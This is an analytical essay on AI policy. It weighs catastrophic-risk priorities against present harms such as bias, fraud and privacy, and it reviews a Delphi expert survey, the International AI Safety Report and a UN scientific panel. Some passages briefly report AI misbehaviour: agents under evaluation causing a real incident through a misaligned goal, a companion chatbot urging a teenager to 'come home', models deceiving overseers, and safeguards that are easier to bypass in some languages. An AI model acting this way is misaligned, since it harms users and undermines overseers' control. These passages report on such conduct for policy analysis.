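The checkpoints argument works best where the two agendas already overlap. Fewer successful scams would give any attacker, human or artificial, fewer ways to gain access. But a fairer hiring program would not stop anyone from making a pathogen, and a ban on predictive policing would not protect a power grid. Officials who worked only on the critics' list would leave those risks unaddressed.

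### Measures that serve one agenda or both

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that learning about one AI danger usually makes people more alert to others, and that most measures against one danger either help with the others or do no harm. Survey experiments on AI headlines are consistent with the first claim. He allows for exceptions, since a fixed budget forces a choice and some quick remedies for today's models will stop working on more capable ones. He sees sharper conflicts among the catastrophic risks themselves, because measures against concentrated power can make it harder to keep AI under control, and measures to control AI can make it harder to prevent concentrated power.

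Arvind Narayanan, who doubts that anyone can estimate the risk of extinction, has said publicly that he was wrong about the argument that attention to catastrophic risks distracts from present harms. He thinks the safety and ethics coalitions have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, although they are generally unwilling to work together. The commentator Mowshowitz suspects, from his own impression of Washington, that any damage is now to safety work, because the Trump administration associates the word "safety" with the ethics agenda and stops listening.

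The exception for fixed budgets is a large one, because dividing a limited budget is the main use of an official ranking. How much the agendas conflict depends on the measure:

| Measure | Use against catastrophe | Use against present harms |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | High | High, if developers must also report fraud, deepfakes and discrimination |
| Outside audits | High | High, but auditors need different skills |
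| Liability | Partial, because no company could pay for mass death | High, if victims can find out what happened |
| Weapons-specific testing | High | Very low |
| Bias audits | Very low | High |

Incident reporting and outside audits are the best candidates for joint work. An office that can demand records from developers could ask about stolen passwords and cloned voices in the same letter. Brauner and Chan point out that audits have already exposed bias in face recognition and might one day catch a system that was evading human control. Reports for the two agendas would still need separate queues, because an early sign of a biological attack could easily get lost among thousands of fraud complaints.

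Testing institutes are probably shorter of staff than of money. A virologist cannot readily switch to studying job applications, and an expert in discrimination law can't judge a protocol for growing viruses, so an institute with ten posts has to choose which specialists to hire. Bias audits also cost less than weapons tests. Two researchers produced *Gender Shades*, while the biology trial in Massachusetts needed a fully equipped laboratory and well over a hundred participants. A small share of a weapons-testing budget could pay for many bias audits, so officials could do far more for the critics' agenda without giving up much of their own.

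Bias auditors want to publish their data and methods, because people turned down by a program need to know how it works. But those who test models for weapons risks have good reason to withhold theirs, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might help someone else make one. California's SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect public safety, cybersecurity or trade secrets. A company could use the same exemptions to hide something embarrassing, and outsiders would struggle to tell.

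The two agendas conflict most directly over open models, which anyone can download. Richards and colleagues accept that restricting these releases makes sense if the aim is to stop an uncontrollable AI system, but they warn that the restrictions may also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh find the same dispute in papers that try to connect AI safety and AI ethics. Safety researchers ask who might misuse an open model, while ethics researchers ask who controls a closed one and who can afford it, and answering one question doesn't settle the other.

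Safeguards can also interfere with each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research in which methods for reducing toxic language made models more biased against marginalized groups, and a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. They recommend studying such conflicts systematically, including whom they harm.

### Attempts to reconcile the camps

Academics were trying to settle this quarrel long before it reached governments. Baum (2016) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that some actions would address near-term and long-term threats at once. Baum (2018) expanded the argument in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calling the factions "presentists" and "futurists". He thought the division that mattered was between people who develop AI for its intellectual interest and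 people who want it to benefit society. The second group could together encourage AI researchers to care about the effects of their work, look for ways to make any AI more beneficial, and press for better policy.

Baum acknowledged that the futurist view can seem harsh. He noted that valuing all lives equally leads some people to fight racial bias and others to neglect it for the sake of the far larger number who might live in the future. His proposal worked better for scientists choosing how to behave than it would for a minister, since everyone at Bletchley would have said they wanted AI to benefit society.

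Later papers tried to remove the division between near-term and long-term concerns. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. Prunkl and Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), split the distinction into four questions: how advanced the AI is, how soon its effects arrive, how certain they are and how extreme. This helps with cases that neither "present" nor "long-term" describes well. An attack that a terrorist plans with today's chatbot, for example, involves current AI and could happen soon, but it is uncertain and extreme.

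The same year, the technical research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) reported that most work relevant to existential safety was also relevant to smaller safety and ethics problems, and presented this overlap as a welcome basis for collaboration. However, the agenda covered technical research, where one method can have many uses. In government oversight, an official who inspects welfare offices cannot test models for weapons knowledge during the same visit.

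In *Bridging the Gap* (2021), Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas set a lower bar for cooperation. They recommended an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from legal theory for an agreement in which people support the same decision for different reasons. One group might want audits because of biased loan decisions and another because of deceptive models, and both could support the same audit law. Labor and civil society groups did something like this when they backed SB 53, a bill on catastrophic risk. Such an agreement can get a law passed, but the agency still has to decide which audits to do first.

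*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh worried that equating AI safety with existential risk would exclude researchers with other motives, mislead the public and make people who doubt the extinction forecasts resist safety measures in general. Most of the papers dealt with practical problems. The largest group concerned noisy or unusual data, which can make a classifier fail, and only a few discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety belongs to the same tradition as aviation and drug safety, and should welcome the whole range of concerns.

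Their method partly produced this result. They searched two academic databases for words beginning with "safe", "robust" and "align", and "robust" is bound to return many papers on noisy data. They also left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the writing on catastrophe appears, as they acknowledge. They still make a good case for a broad definition, but funders cannot use a broad definition to decide what to fund first.

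Loi and colleagues doubt that near-term and long-term work can be reconciled while one side calculates as longtermists do. The two could inform each other in theory, they say, but "one framework is designed to override the other". This is true of anyone who gives extinction near-infinite weight. But someone who only wants to prevent a million deaths has no priority that automatically overrides all others, and can bargain over a budget.

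Few researchers try to bridge AI safety and AI ethics. In their 2026 study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed only 59 of 3,536 papers as bridging the two fields' research problems, 38 from safety and 21 from ethics. Many of these papers are about whose values an AI system should follow, and none is about making models robust against attack. Thirteen of the 38 safety papers discuss public oversight, including audits and incident reports, but only one of the 21 ethics papers does, although AI ethics researchers pioneered AI auditing.

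## Expert rankings that put every harm on one scale

Because so few researchers work on both present harms and catastrophe, comparisons between them usually come from someone who knows one side much better. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by having specialists in each risk rate it on a common scale. They ran a Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries. In this kind of survey, people answer the same questions in several rounds without meeting. Between rounds, they see everyone else's anonymous answers and reasons and can change their own. This clears up misunderstandings without letting the most eminent participant decide the result.

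### How the study worked

The experts answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. They considered 24 risks, from toxic content to AI-enabled weapons, and rated the severity of only those they said they knew about. About 100 claimed expertise in discrimination, 106 in privacy and 93 in fraud, compared with 84 in weapons and cyberattacks, so the panel included many people who study present harms.

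For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on a comparable scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organizations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

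These thresholds are much higher than those in California's SB 53, but the harm does not have to come from a single incident, so slow harms could qualify.

### What came out on top

The table gives the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual, on a scale from 1 to 5, along with the average chance of catastrophe by 2030.

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
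|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident. "Competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The order of the five means very little, because three are tied and only 0.05 points separate first from last. Moving just over one of the 100 points from "negligible" to "catastrophic" would close that gap.

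Weapons and cyberattacks rank high, as they do on official lists. Power centralization and false information rank close to them, though neither is a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Environmental harm, at 12%, and inequality and unemployment, at 11%, also stayed above a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The category closest to loss of control, AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's, fell to 9%. Taken literally, these figures make inequality and unemployment a slightly greater concern than rogue AI, but the difference is too small to rely on, and some of the concern about rogue AI also falls under dangerous capabilities.

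All the experts could choose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but no risk was chosen by a majority. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, at 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%.

Fraud, discrimination and loss of privacy, the critics' best-documented harms, all had average severities below 3.44, and none was among the five most common concerns. With mitigations, experts gave each between a 5% and a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

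Some of the experts' written comments help explain the ranking. One expert was sure that biased software would do real damage in hiring, credit and health care, and put 70 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic", for an average score of 3.3, too low for the top five. A privacy expert likewise expected large leaks to be frequent and catastrophes to be rare. Both expected serious harm, but the highest-ranked risks had a larger chance of extreme harm.

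### How the scale equates unlike harms

To compare lost money with lost rights, the researchers had to decide what counted as equally bad. Their scale covered ten kinds of harm, and it gave the same rating, "severe", to a privacy breach affecting more than 1 million people and an event that killed up to 1 million people.

The scale also treats $100 billion in losses as being as bad as 1 million deaths, which values each death at $100,000. US agencies typically value preventing a death at more than $10 million when they weigh the cost of safety rules, and at that rate $100 billion corresponds to fewer than 10,000 deaths. A risk that mainly costs money can therefore become a "catastrophe" on this scale much more easily than one that mainly kills people. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study with the University of Queensland, compounded this effect by telling the experts to rate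 a risk that could cause several types of harm at the highest level any of those harms reached.

This matters most for inequality and unemployment. One expert pointed out that if 1 million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the catastrophic level, even if society as a whole was flourishing. The 11% chance of catastrophe may therefore refer partly to a painful but manageable disruption of the labor market, so it is only weak evidence that experts think AI-driven unemployment is nearly as dangerous as an engineered pandemic.

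Some experts apparently added up losses over the whole five years. One wrote that AI scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year", which matches $100 billion spread over five years. The FBI's count of AI-related losses in 2025 would have to be about 22 times higher to reach $20 billion. Worldwide losses might reach it, but nobody has measured them. Another comment made the same claim about cyberattacks that involve AI. If several experts reasoned this way, the high rating for weapons and cyberattacks partly reflects ordinary cybercrime and is weaker evidence of the sudden disaster that officials fear.

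The average severity score can also hide large differences in expected loss. As MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains, the score is a weighted average that treats the five severity levels as the numbers 1 to 5. Suppose one risk is certain to do "substantial" harm, which on the financial scale means at most $100 million. Another has an even chance of doing negligible harm or costing $100 billion. Both score 3.0, although the second has an expected loss of about $50 billion, at least 500 times that of the first. The expected-loss argument for putting catastrophe first therefore supports ranking risks by their chance of catastrophe instead. On that measure, false information ranks well below dangerous capabilities, and the official list looks somewhat better.

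Even that measure puts human extinction and a $100 billion loss in the same top category, "catastrophic", so it can't reflect the main concern of people who worry about existential risk.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They accept that the examples at each level may not be equivalent, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer to 100 million deaths than to 1 million. Their financial scale also has a gap between $10 billion, where "severe" stops, and $100 billion, and one expert asked where to put a loss in that range.

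Another expert asked whether to count all the harm from a system or only the harm beyond what would have happened anyway. The answer could change a rating considerably. The example was a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, so they wait longer for a transplant and some die. The alternative to the formula might be an expensive blood test that the same patients couldn't get.

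### Overlapping categories

The 24 categories overlap too much for readers to take their ranks at face value. An AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon fits under both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities", so concern about that one scenario can raise the ranks of two of the top five risks. Inequality has its own category and also appears in the definition of power centralization.

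The "weapons and cyberattacks" category also includes autonomous weapons, which armies are developing and which official rankings often leave out. The experts gave the whole category one rating, so nobody can tell how high they would have ranked biological weapons alone.

The harms that concern the critics are grouped just as awkwardly. Fraud, blackmail, sexual deepfakes and students' plagiarism share one category, while discrimination is split between unfair treatment and systems that work less well for some groups. A respondent who could choose only three top concerns might have included discrimination if it had been a single item. "False information" is defined as falsehoods that AI spreads inadvertently, but one expert justified a high rating partly by citing the cost of scams, which belong in another category.

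### Why every risk scored above 5%

The experts gave all 24 risks, including toxic content and declining appreciation of human creativity, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, even with mitigations. If the risks were independent, 5% for each would imply about a 71% chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures because the outcomes are probably correlated. The calculation is still a useful check on whether the individual estimates are believable.

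The format may be part of the explanation, because people dividing 100 points among five boxes tend to put a few in each, often in round numbers. An average can also hide deep disagreement. If nine experts say zero and the tenth says 50%, the average is 5%, which none of them chose. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the probability of the extreme outcomes.

Professional forecasters have generally given much lower probabilities for AI disasters. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but those were for disasters that killed about 800 million people, so the two sets of estimates are not directly comparable. They also note that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do.

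These experts were also more likely than others to be worried. The researchers emailed specialists and asked them to suggest colleagues, and 163 of the 826 people they invited in these ways completed the survey. Others came through professional networks or signed up on a public form. People who think AI is dangerous are more likely to volunteer for a survey about its dangers, and each risk was rated by people who had chosen to specialize in it. This probably raised the scores on both sides of the dispute, so it distorts the absolute probabilities more than the ranking.

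Most of the panel worked in universities or other research organizations, and 79% came from Europe or North America. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* says the participants included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes, so the ranking was not fully independent of the official bodies whose priorities are in question. The researchers also did not set out to recruit fraud victims or workers managed by software, who should have a say according to the 2023 open letter. A different panel might have judged different harms unbearable.

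The last round ended too early to reflect evidence that might have helped each side. It closed in November 2025, just before the Grok episode and several months before AI models began beating the UK institute's simulated networks.

### Two earlier rankings

In November 2024 an expert group at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, published a list of ten priority risks from future AI. Malicious cyber activity came first, followed by a single entry for manipulation, disinformation and fraud. Privacy violations and inequality were also on the list. The list therefore already mixed governments' priorities with those of their critics, but readers can't tell whether the group considered fraud or disinformation more important because the two share an entry.

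*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) compared the views of 120 AI experts with those of 400 registered US voters. Participants rated how likely each of 18 scenarios was and, separately, how much damage it would do. The scenarios included discrimination, economic instability and terrorist use of AI weapons. Separate ratings show whether people disagree about likelihood, damage or both. If two people differ only about likelihood, for instance, more evidence about how an attack might happen could bring them closer.

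Voters and experts both thought existential disasters much less likely than economic or ethical harms but much more damaging. Hoes and Gilardi likewise found that Americans considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Voters rated the risks as more likely and more damaging overall than experts did, with an especially large difference in expected damage for misuse, such as terrorism. They also wanted AI development to go more slowly. Nothing in these results suggests that voters regarded the catastrophic risks as a distraction.

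The researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences and offered a $50 gift card for ten minutes' work, but only 1.5% took part. The experts' views may therefore not represent even those of machine-learning researchers, who mostly build AI and do not necessarily study its effects.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that governments should balance their efforts across all classes of risk, "effectively nullifying the near-vs-long-term debate". That goes too far, because if people consider one harm likely and another devastating, someone still has to decide how to weigh likelihood against severity, which is what the two camps disagree about.

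### What the critics can take from the rankings

The rankings support the complaint that official definitions of catastrophe are too narrow. Once the Delphi experts could count slow harms, they placed concentrated power close to weapons and kept unemployment above the 10% mark. Trade unions and critics of corporate power can both fairly cite these results. The experts also thought that users and the general public were the most vulnerable to AI risks, while developers and governments were the most responsible for dealing with them. Unions and rights groups told Sunak something similar in 2023.

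The rankings do not support moving fraud, sexual deepfakes or discrimination above weapons and cyberattacks. Critics could reply that the experts' probabilities are guesses, which is true of those for the most extreme outcomes. But the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks and the 11% for unemployment came from the same method, so a critic who rejects the first as a guess can't rely on the second.

The Delphi ranking is also little help in setting budgets, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost. They left "pragmatic mitigations" vague, so one expert may have imagined a few voluntary audits and another a strict licensing law. With these mitigations, the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about 9 percentage points for weapons and cyberattacks. This might mean that experts know of good defenses, or only that a higher estimate has more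 room to fall.

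## How the International AI Safety Report handled both agendas

The International AI Safety Report is governments' main joint attempt to review present and catastrophic harms together. It grew out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who signed the extinction statement. The first full edition, in January 2025, had sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment as well as on bioweapons and loss of control. The second, in February 2026, had no section on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment.

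### The wording at Bletchley

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration is broader than the British introduction to the summit, which had left discrimination to other forums. The signatories noted that people already encounter AI in housing, employment, health and justice. They said that governments had to address issues including human rights, fairness, bias mitigation and privacy. They called these issues "critically important" and affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of addressing them.

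They then turned to "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity, biotechnology, and frontier systems that might amplify disinformation. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called it "especially urgent" to understand these risks better.

The signatories treated everything on the declaration's list as urgent, and frontier risk as especially so. They welcomed work on fairness and privacy in "existing fora", but adopted their own agenda for frontier risk, with shared research, testing tools and national policies. Critics and defenders of the official ranking can both quote the declaration accurately, but nearly all of its specific commitments are about frontier risk.

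### Room for both in 2025

The scientific report came out of that agenda. In May 2024 its writers published an interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups that both later editions kept:

- Malicious use covers people who deliberately do harm with AI.
- Malfunctions are failures that nobody intended, such as false answers.
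- Systemic risks come from widespread use across society and the economy, even if each system works as its developer meant it to. The EU's AI Act uses the same term differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

This scheme sorts harms by how they arise, not by how large or certain they are. Scams and biological attacks both count as malicious use, while biased answers and AI systems that escape control both count as malfunctions. The report could therefore cover both agendas without ranking them by importance. It did distinguish between kinds of evidence, calling bias a "well-evidenced problem" and attributing the concern about biological weapons to "some experts".

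The full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), drew on 96 experts, including nominees of 30 governments. It covered most of what the critics at Bletchley had complained about, though it did not aim to assess every effect of AI on society. The two editions' tables of contents roughly show how much space each subject received.

| Subject | Pages in 2025 | Pages in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
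| Fake content and crime | 5 | 5 |
| Manipulation | 5 | 7 |
| Cyberattacks | 7 | 7 |
| Biological and chemical attacks | 9 | 7 |
| Reliability | 4 | 5 |
| Bias | 8 | none |
| Loss of control | 10 | 8 |
| Labor markets | 9 | 5 |
| Gap between countries in AI research | 4 | none |
| Market concentration | 5 | none |
| Environment | 11 | none |
| Privacy | 5 | none |
| Copyright | 5 | none |
| Human autonomy | none | 7 |
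| Total | 87 | 51 |

The longest section of the 2025 report was on the environment, ahead of those on loss of control and biological attack, so it would be hard to argue from this edition that concern about catastrophe had excluded other subjects. The section's length doesn't show that Bengio considered the environment the greatest danger, since a subject with more parts may need more pages.

### The narrowing to emerging risks

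Bengio and colleagues limited the second edition to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that the 2025 edition had also addressed "bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright". Those four subjects had filled 29 of that edition's 87 pages on risks. Bengio and colleagues also dropped the sections on market concentration and on the research gap between countries, although they still discuss inequality between rich and poor countries.

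The dangers that dominate official lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. They took up 30% of the report's risk pages in 2025 and 43% in 2026. Their share rose even though their coverage shrank by four pages, because coverage of the other subjects shrank far more.

Even so, more than half of the 2026 pages on risk concern something other than catastrophe. The report kept its sections on scams, blackmail and sexual deepfakes, on unreliable answers, and on the effect of AI on jobs. A new section on human autonomy covers whether people who rely on AI lose the habit of thinking critically. It also discusses companion apps, which have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of growing loneliness. Fraud, sexual deepfakes and job loss are among the harms that critics most often say governments neglect. The report dropped another of these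 harms, discrimination, which AI ethics researchers have studied more than any of the critics' other subjects.

In the foreword, Bengio, the report's chair, gave two reasons for narrowing its scope, a decision he said followed "extensive consultation". The first was that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, as it is at the frontier of AI. The second was that a narrower report would complement other efforts, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The report also cited the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories had treated frontier risks as a distinct category.

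### Uncertainty as a reason

The first reason is sensible, though limited. A government can order an audit to find out whether a hiring program is biased, but it can't audit a model that nobody has built, so it needs experts more in that case to sort good arguments from bad ones. Bengio and colleagues chose to concentrate on the areas where scientific understanding is "thinnest". They describe an "evidence dilemma", in which officials who act early may choose useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for proof may leave people exposed.

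That standard doesn't match the subjects they kept. They write in the introduction that some of the retained risks, such as harm from AI-generated media, "now have robust empirical evidence". If strong evidence were a reason to leave a subject out, they should have left out deepfakes as well as bias.

Uncertainty about scale is as good a reason to review the evidence on bias as on scams. Few dispute that criminals use AI, but there are no good figures for how often. The extent of discrimination is also uncertain. Experiments on hiring models contradict each other on whether women gain or lose, and nobody knows how many applicants biased programs have rejected.

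The International AI Safety Report may have kept certain risks because they grow as models become more capable. A stronger model will probably be better at hacking, persuading people and doing office work, but it need not be more biased, and a copyright dispute depends mainly on what the developer used for training. The report doesn't state this rule, but the rule would fit most of its choices better than uncertainty does.

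If risks were chosen for either their uncertainty or their link to frontier AI, it is hard to see why loss of control should get eight pages and the environment none. Developers have generally made models more capable by using more computing power, which takes electricity and often water. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues thought environmental harm was roughly as likely to become catastrophic as AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's.

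### The UN panel as a reason

The second reason resembles the division of labor that British officials proposed in 2023, and it too depends on the other body doing its part. When Bengio's second edition came out on February 3, 2026, nobody could yet know whether the UN panel would do its part. The General Assembly had created the panel in August 2025, but it first met on March 3, 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

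The panel then worked quickly. It has 40 members from all regions, and its co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. With the same person helping to lead both efforts, coordination should have been easier than usual. On July 1, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report, which took up the four dropped subjects very unevenly:

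- On bias, the panel states that AI can cause illegal discrimination, often against women, children and racial minorities, but it gives no error rate and describes no victim of a biased decision. It is much more specific about language. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".
- On privacy, it calls the constant collection and reuse of data a "formidable challenge". It also warns that AI makes it easier to monitor whole populations, and notes that companion chatbots collect intimate details from their users.
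- On the environment, it lists energy and water use, emissions, pressure on mineral supplies and electronic waste, without estimating any of them. It says nobody has standard methods for measuring these effects over the whole life of an AI system.
- Copyright appears only in passing. The panel mentions "legal clarity on copyrighted training data" as something that would attract investment, and asks how copyright law should adapt. Writers and artists who want payment for their work will find almost nothing about it.

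A few paragraphs therefore replaced the 29 pages on these subjects in Bengio's 2025 edition. But the panel wrote at length about market concentration and the gap between countries, the two subjects the Safety Report's footnote hadn't mentioned. It reported that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China had 15%. It also cited a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in major discussions of AI governance.

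The panel also broadened the agenda by treating child safety as a subject of its own. It cites an estimate that people have turned photographs of 1.2 million children in 11 countries into sexualized deepfakes, and describes the death of a 14-year-old boy whose companion chatbot had urged him to "come home" to it. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report had no section devoted to these present harms.

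But the panel also covered cyberattacks, jobs and loss of control, all of which the Safety Report had kept. The General Assembly limited the panel's work to non-military uses, so it can't help critics who want official bodies to examine AI in warfare.

Besides its annual reports, the panel publishes shorter briefs. In July it said that it planned briefs on the environment and child safety, among other subjects, but the first was about loss of control. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains this choice by citing that summer's Hugging Face incident, which was caused by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. Bengio said that the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it, "in a real system, not a laboratory". The panel did not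 predict a severe loss of control, but it concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that more capable agents could be controlled.

The body that was supposed to complement a report on frontier risks devoted its first brief to one of those risks, though it is reasonable for a scientific body to respond to a major incident within months. The UN Innovation Network's library entry, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, describes another brief, listed under November 20, 2026, on what countries need in order to benefit from AI. This brief comes closer to the dropped subjects, since it reports that models perform worse in many underrepresented languages and that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some of them.

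The second reason for the narrowing was therefore partly right. The panel does cover human rights and inequality, and it has been meeting for less than a year. Its next annual report, which will inform a UN meeting in May 2027 according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, could go into much more depth. But nobody made sure that the dropped subjects would be covered elsewhere before dropping them, and copyright still gets little coverage.

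### Critics among the writers and reviewers

The group behind the narrowing included critics. Arvind Narayanan, who argues that forecasts of extinction are too unreliable to guide policy, was a senior adviser for both editions, and Sayash Kapoor, who made the argument with him, was one of the writers. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who developed the idea of accumulative risk, joined the writers in 2026.

Two researchers closely linked to the dropped subjects are listed as writers in 2025 but not in 2026. Deborah Raji is known for auditing commercial AI for bias, and Emma Strubell for measuring the energy used to train models. The narrower scope may explain their absence, but many other names changed too, so they may have left for unrelated reasons.

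Civil society groups also reviewed drafts. In 2026 they included the Ada Lovelace Institute and Mozilla, which had both criticized the Bletchley agenda, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organization that examines automated decisions. The list of reviewers includes no trade union, although the 2023 open letter had asked for equal representation for workers. The companies that reviewed drafts included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

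Judging by these names, critics could comment on the report, but being named is only weak evidence that they approved of it. The writers considered reviewers' comments and used them "where appropriate", and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent any contributor's views. Part of the secretariat is in the UK AI Security Institute, which had dropped bias from its own work in 2025, and a reader might suspect that this decision influenced the report. According to Bengio and colleagues, though, the writing team had full discretion over the content.

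Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) noted that the new edition covers discrimination only briefly, whereas the previous year's edition covered it more fully. The article quoted one of the few remaining passages, which concerns developers' attempts to make a model reflect many groups' values. Some researchers argue that most technical ways of doing this "potentially distract from" deeper problems such as bias and concentrated wealth. The report therefore still includes a version of the distraction argument, applied to a technical method.

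### Selection without a ranking

Neither edition ranks harms by importance. Bengio and colleagues say that governments started the series so that institutions could act in proportion to the "severity and likelihood" of each risk, but they don't compare risks on either measure. Computer Weekly reports that they list how to prioritize such different risks among the unsolved challenges. Fake content and crime come first in the chapter on risks and biological weapons come fourth, but this order isn't a ranking.

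Choosing which subjects to cover is still a way of ranking them, and it is harder to argue with than a numbered list because a missing subject comes with no evidence to dispute. If the International AI Safety Report had ranked discrimination last, a critic could have asked why and disputed the evidence.

The risk is greatest for readers who treat the 2026 contents list as complete. If a health ministry used it as a checklist before buying a chatbot for patients, officials would ask whether the chatbot invents facts and whether patients or doctors might rely on it too much. They might never ask whether it gives worse advice to some ethnic groups or what happens to patients' data. Someone who compared the two editions might also conclude that bias had become less of a problem since 2025, which the writers neither say nor imply.

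The report discloses its narrower scope, but not prominently. The foreword mentions the narrowing without naming the missing subjects, the executive summary defines emerging risks without saying what falls outside them, and the passage on changes since 2025 describes new models and forecasts. Only a footnote identifies what is missing. Even Computer Weekly, which noticed how little there was on discrimination, mistakenly reported that the edition covered threats to the environment. A busy official could easily make the same mistake. An extra page could have prevented it by listing every subject from 2025 and the body now responsible for it, with a blank where there was none.

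Even when a report is broad, news coverage may give readers a narrower picture. The UN panel gave human rights and inequality as much prominence as security, but The Express Tribune's *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), a Reuters story, put catastrophe in its headline. A day later, Euronews' *Window to control AI is narrowing as UN warns of growing inequality* (2026) mentioned both the control of AI and inequality in its headline.

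## How governments divided the work between institutions

A government can leave discrimination off its main list of AI risks without neglecting it, if another agency has the legal power and staff to act. Officials have relied on this argument since Bletchley, and the chair of the 2026 International AI Safety Report used a version of it to explain that report's narrower scope. The argument is easier to check for a single country, because its regulators have known budgets and its legislators can question them, as British MPs and peers did in February 2026.

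### The institute that Sunak promised

In a speech on October 26, 2023, Sunak announced an AI Safety Institute that would examine everything "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", Computer Weekly reported. He said he had already put £100 million into the taskforce that grew into the institute. In its official announcement, the UK government made almost the same promise and named loss of control as the extreme case.

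Officials therefore kept bias out of a two-day diplomatic meeting but included it in the work of a permanent body. Matt Clifford, who represented Sunak in preparing the summit, told MPs that unacceptable bias was "a safety risk", according to a UK Parliament transcript.

The technology department's founding paper, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), set out four areas for early tests:

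- abilities that criminals or terrorists could misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or biology
- effects on society, including biased outputs, "systemic discrimination", loss of privacy and damage to democracy
- weaknesses in the safeguards that developers put on their models
- abilities that might lead to loss of control, such as deceiving the people in charge

The institute would study effects on society partly after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used the model. This was a sensible way to study discrimination, which is hard to find in advance. But the institute would not be a regulator, so even if it found that a chatbot marked down women's job applications, it could not stop an employer from using the chatbot.

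The institute did do some work on bias. In February 2024 it published early results that included findings of racial bias in AI-generated images.

### A new name and a narrower remit

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

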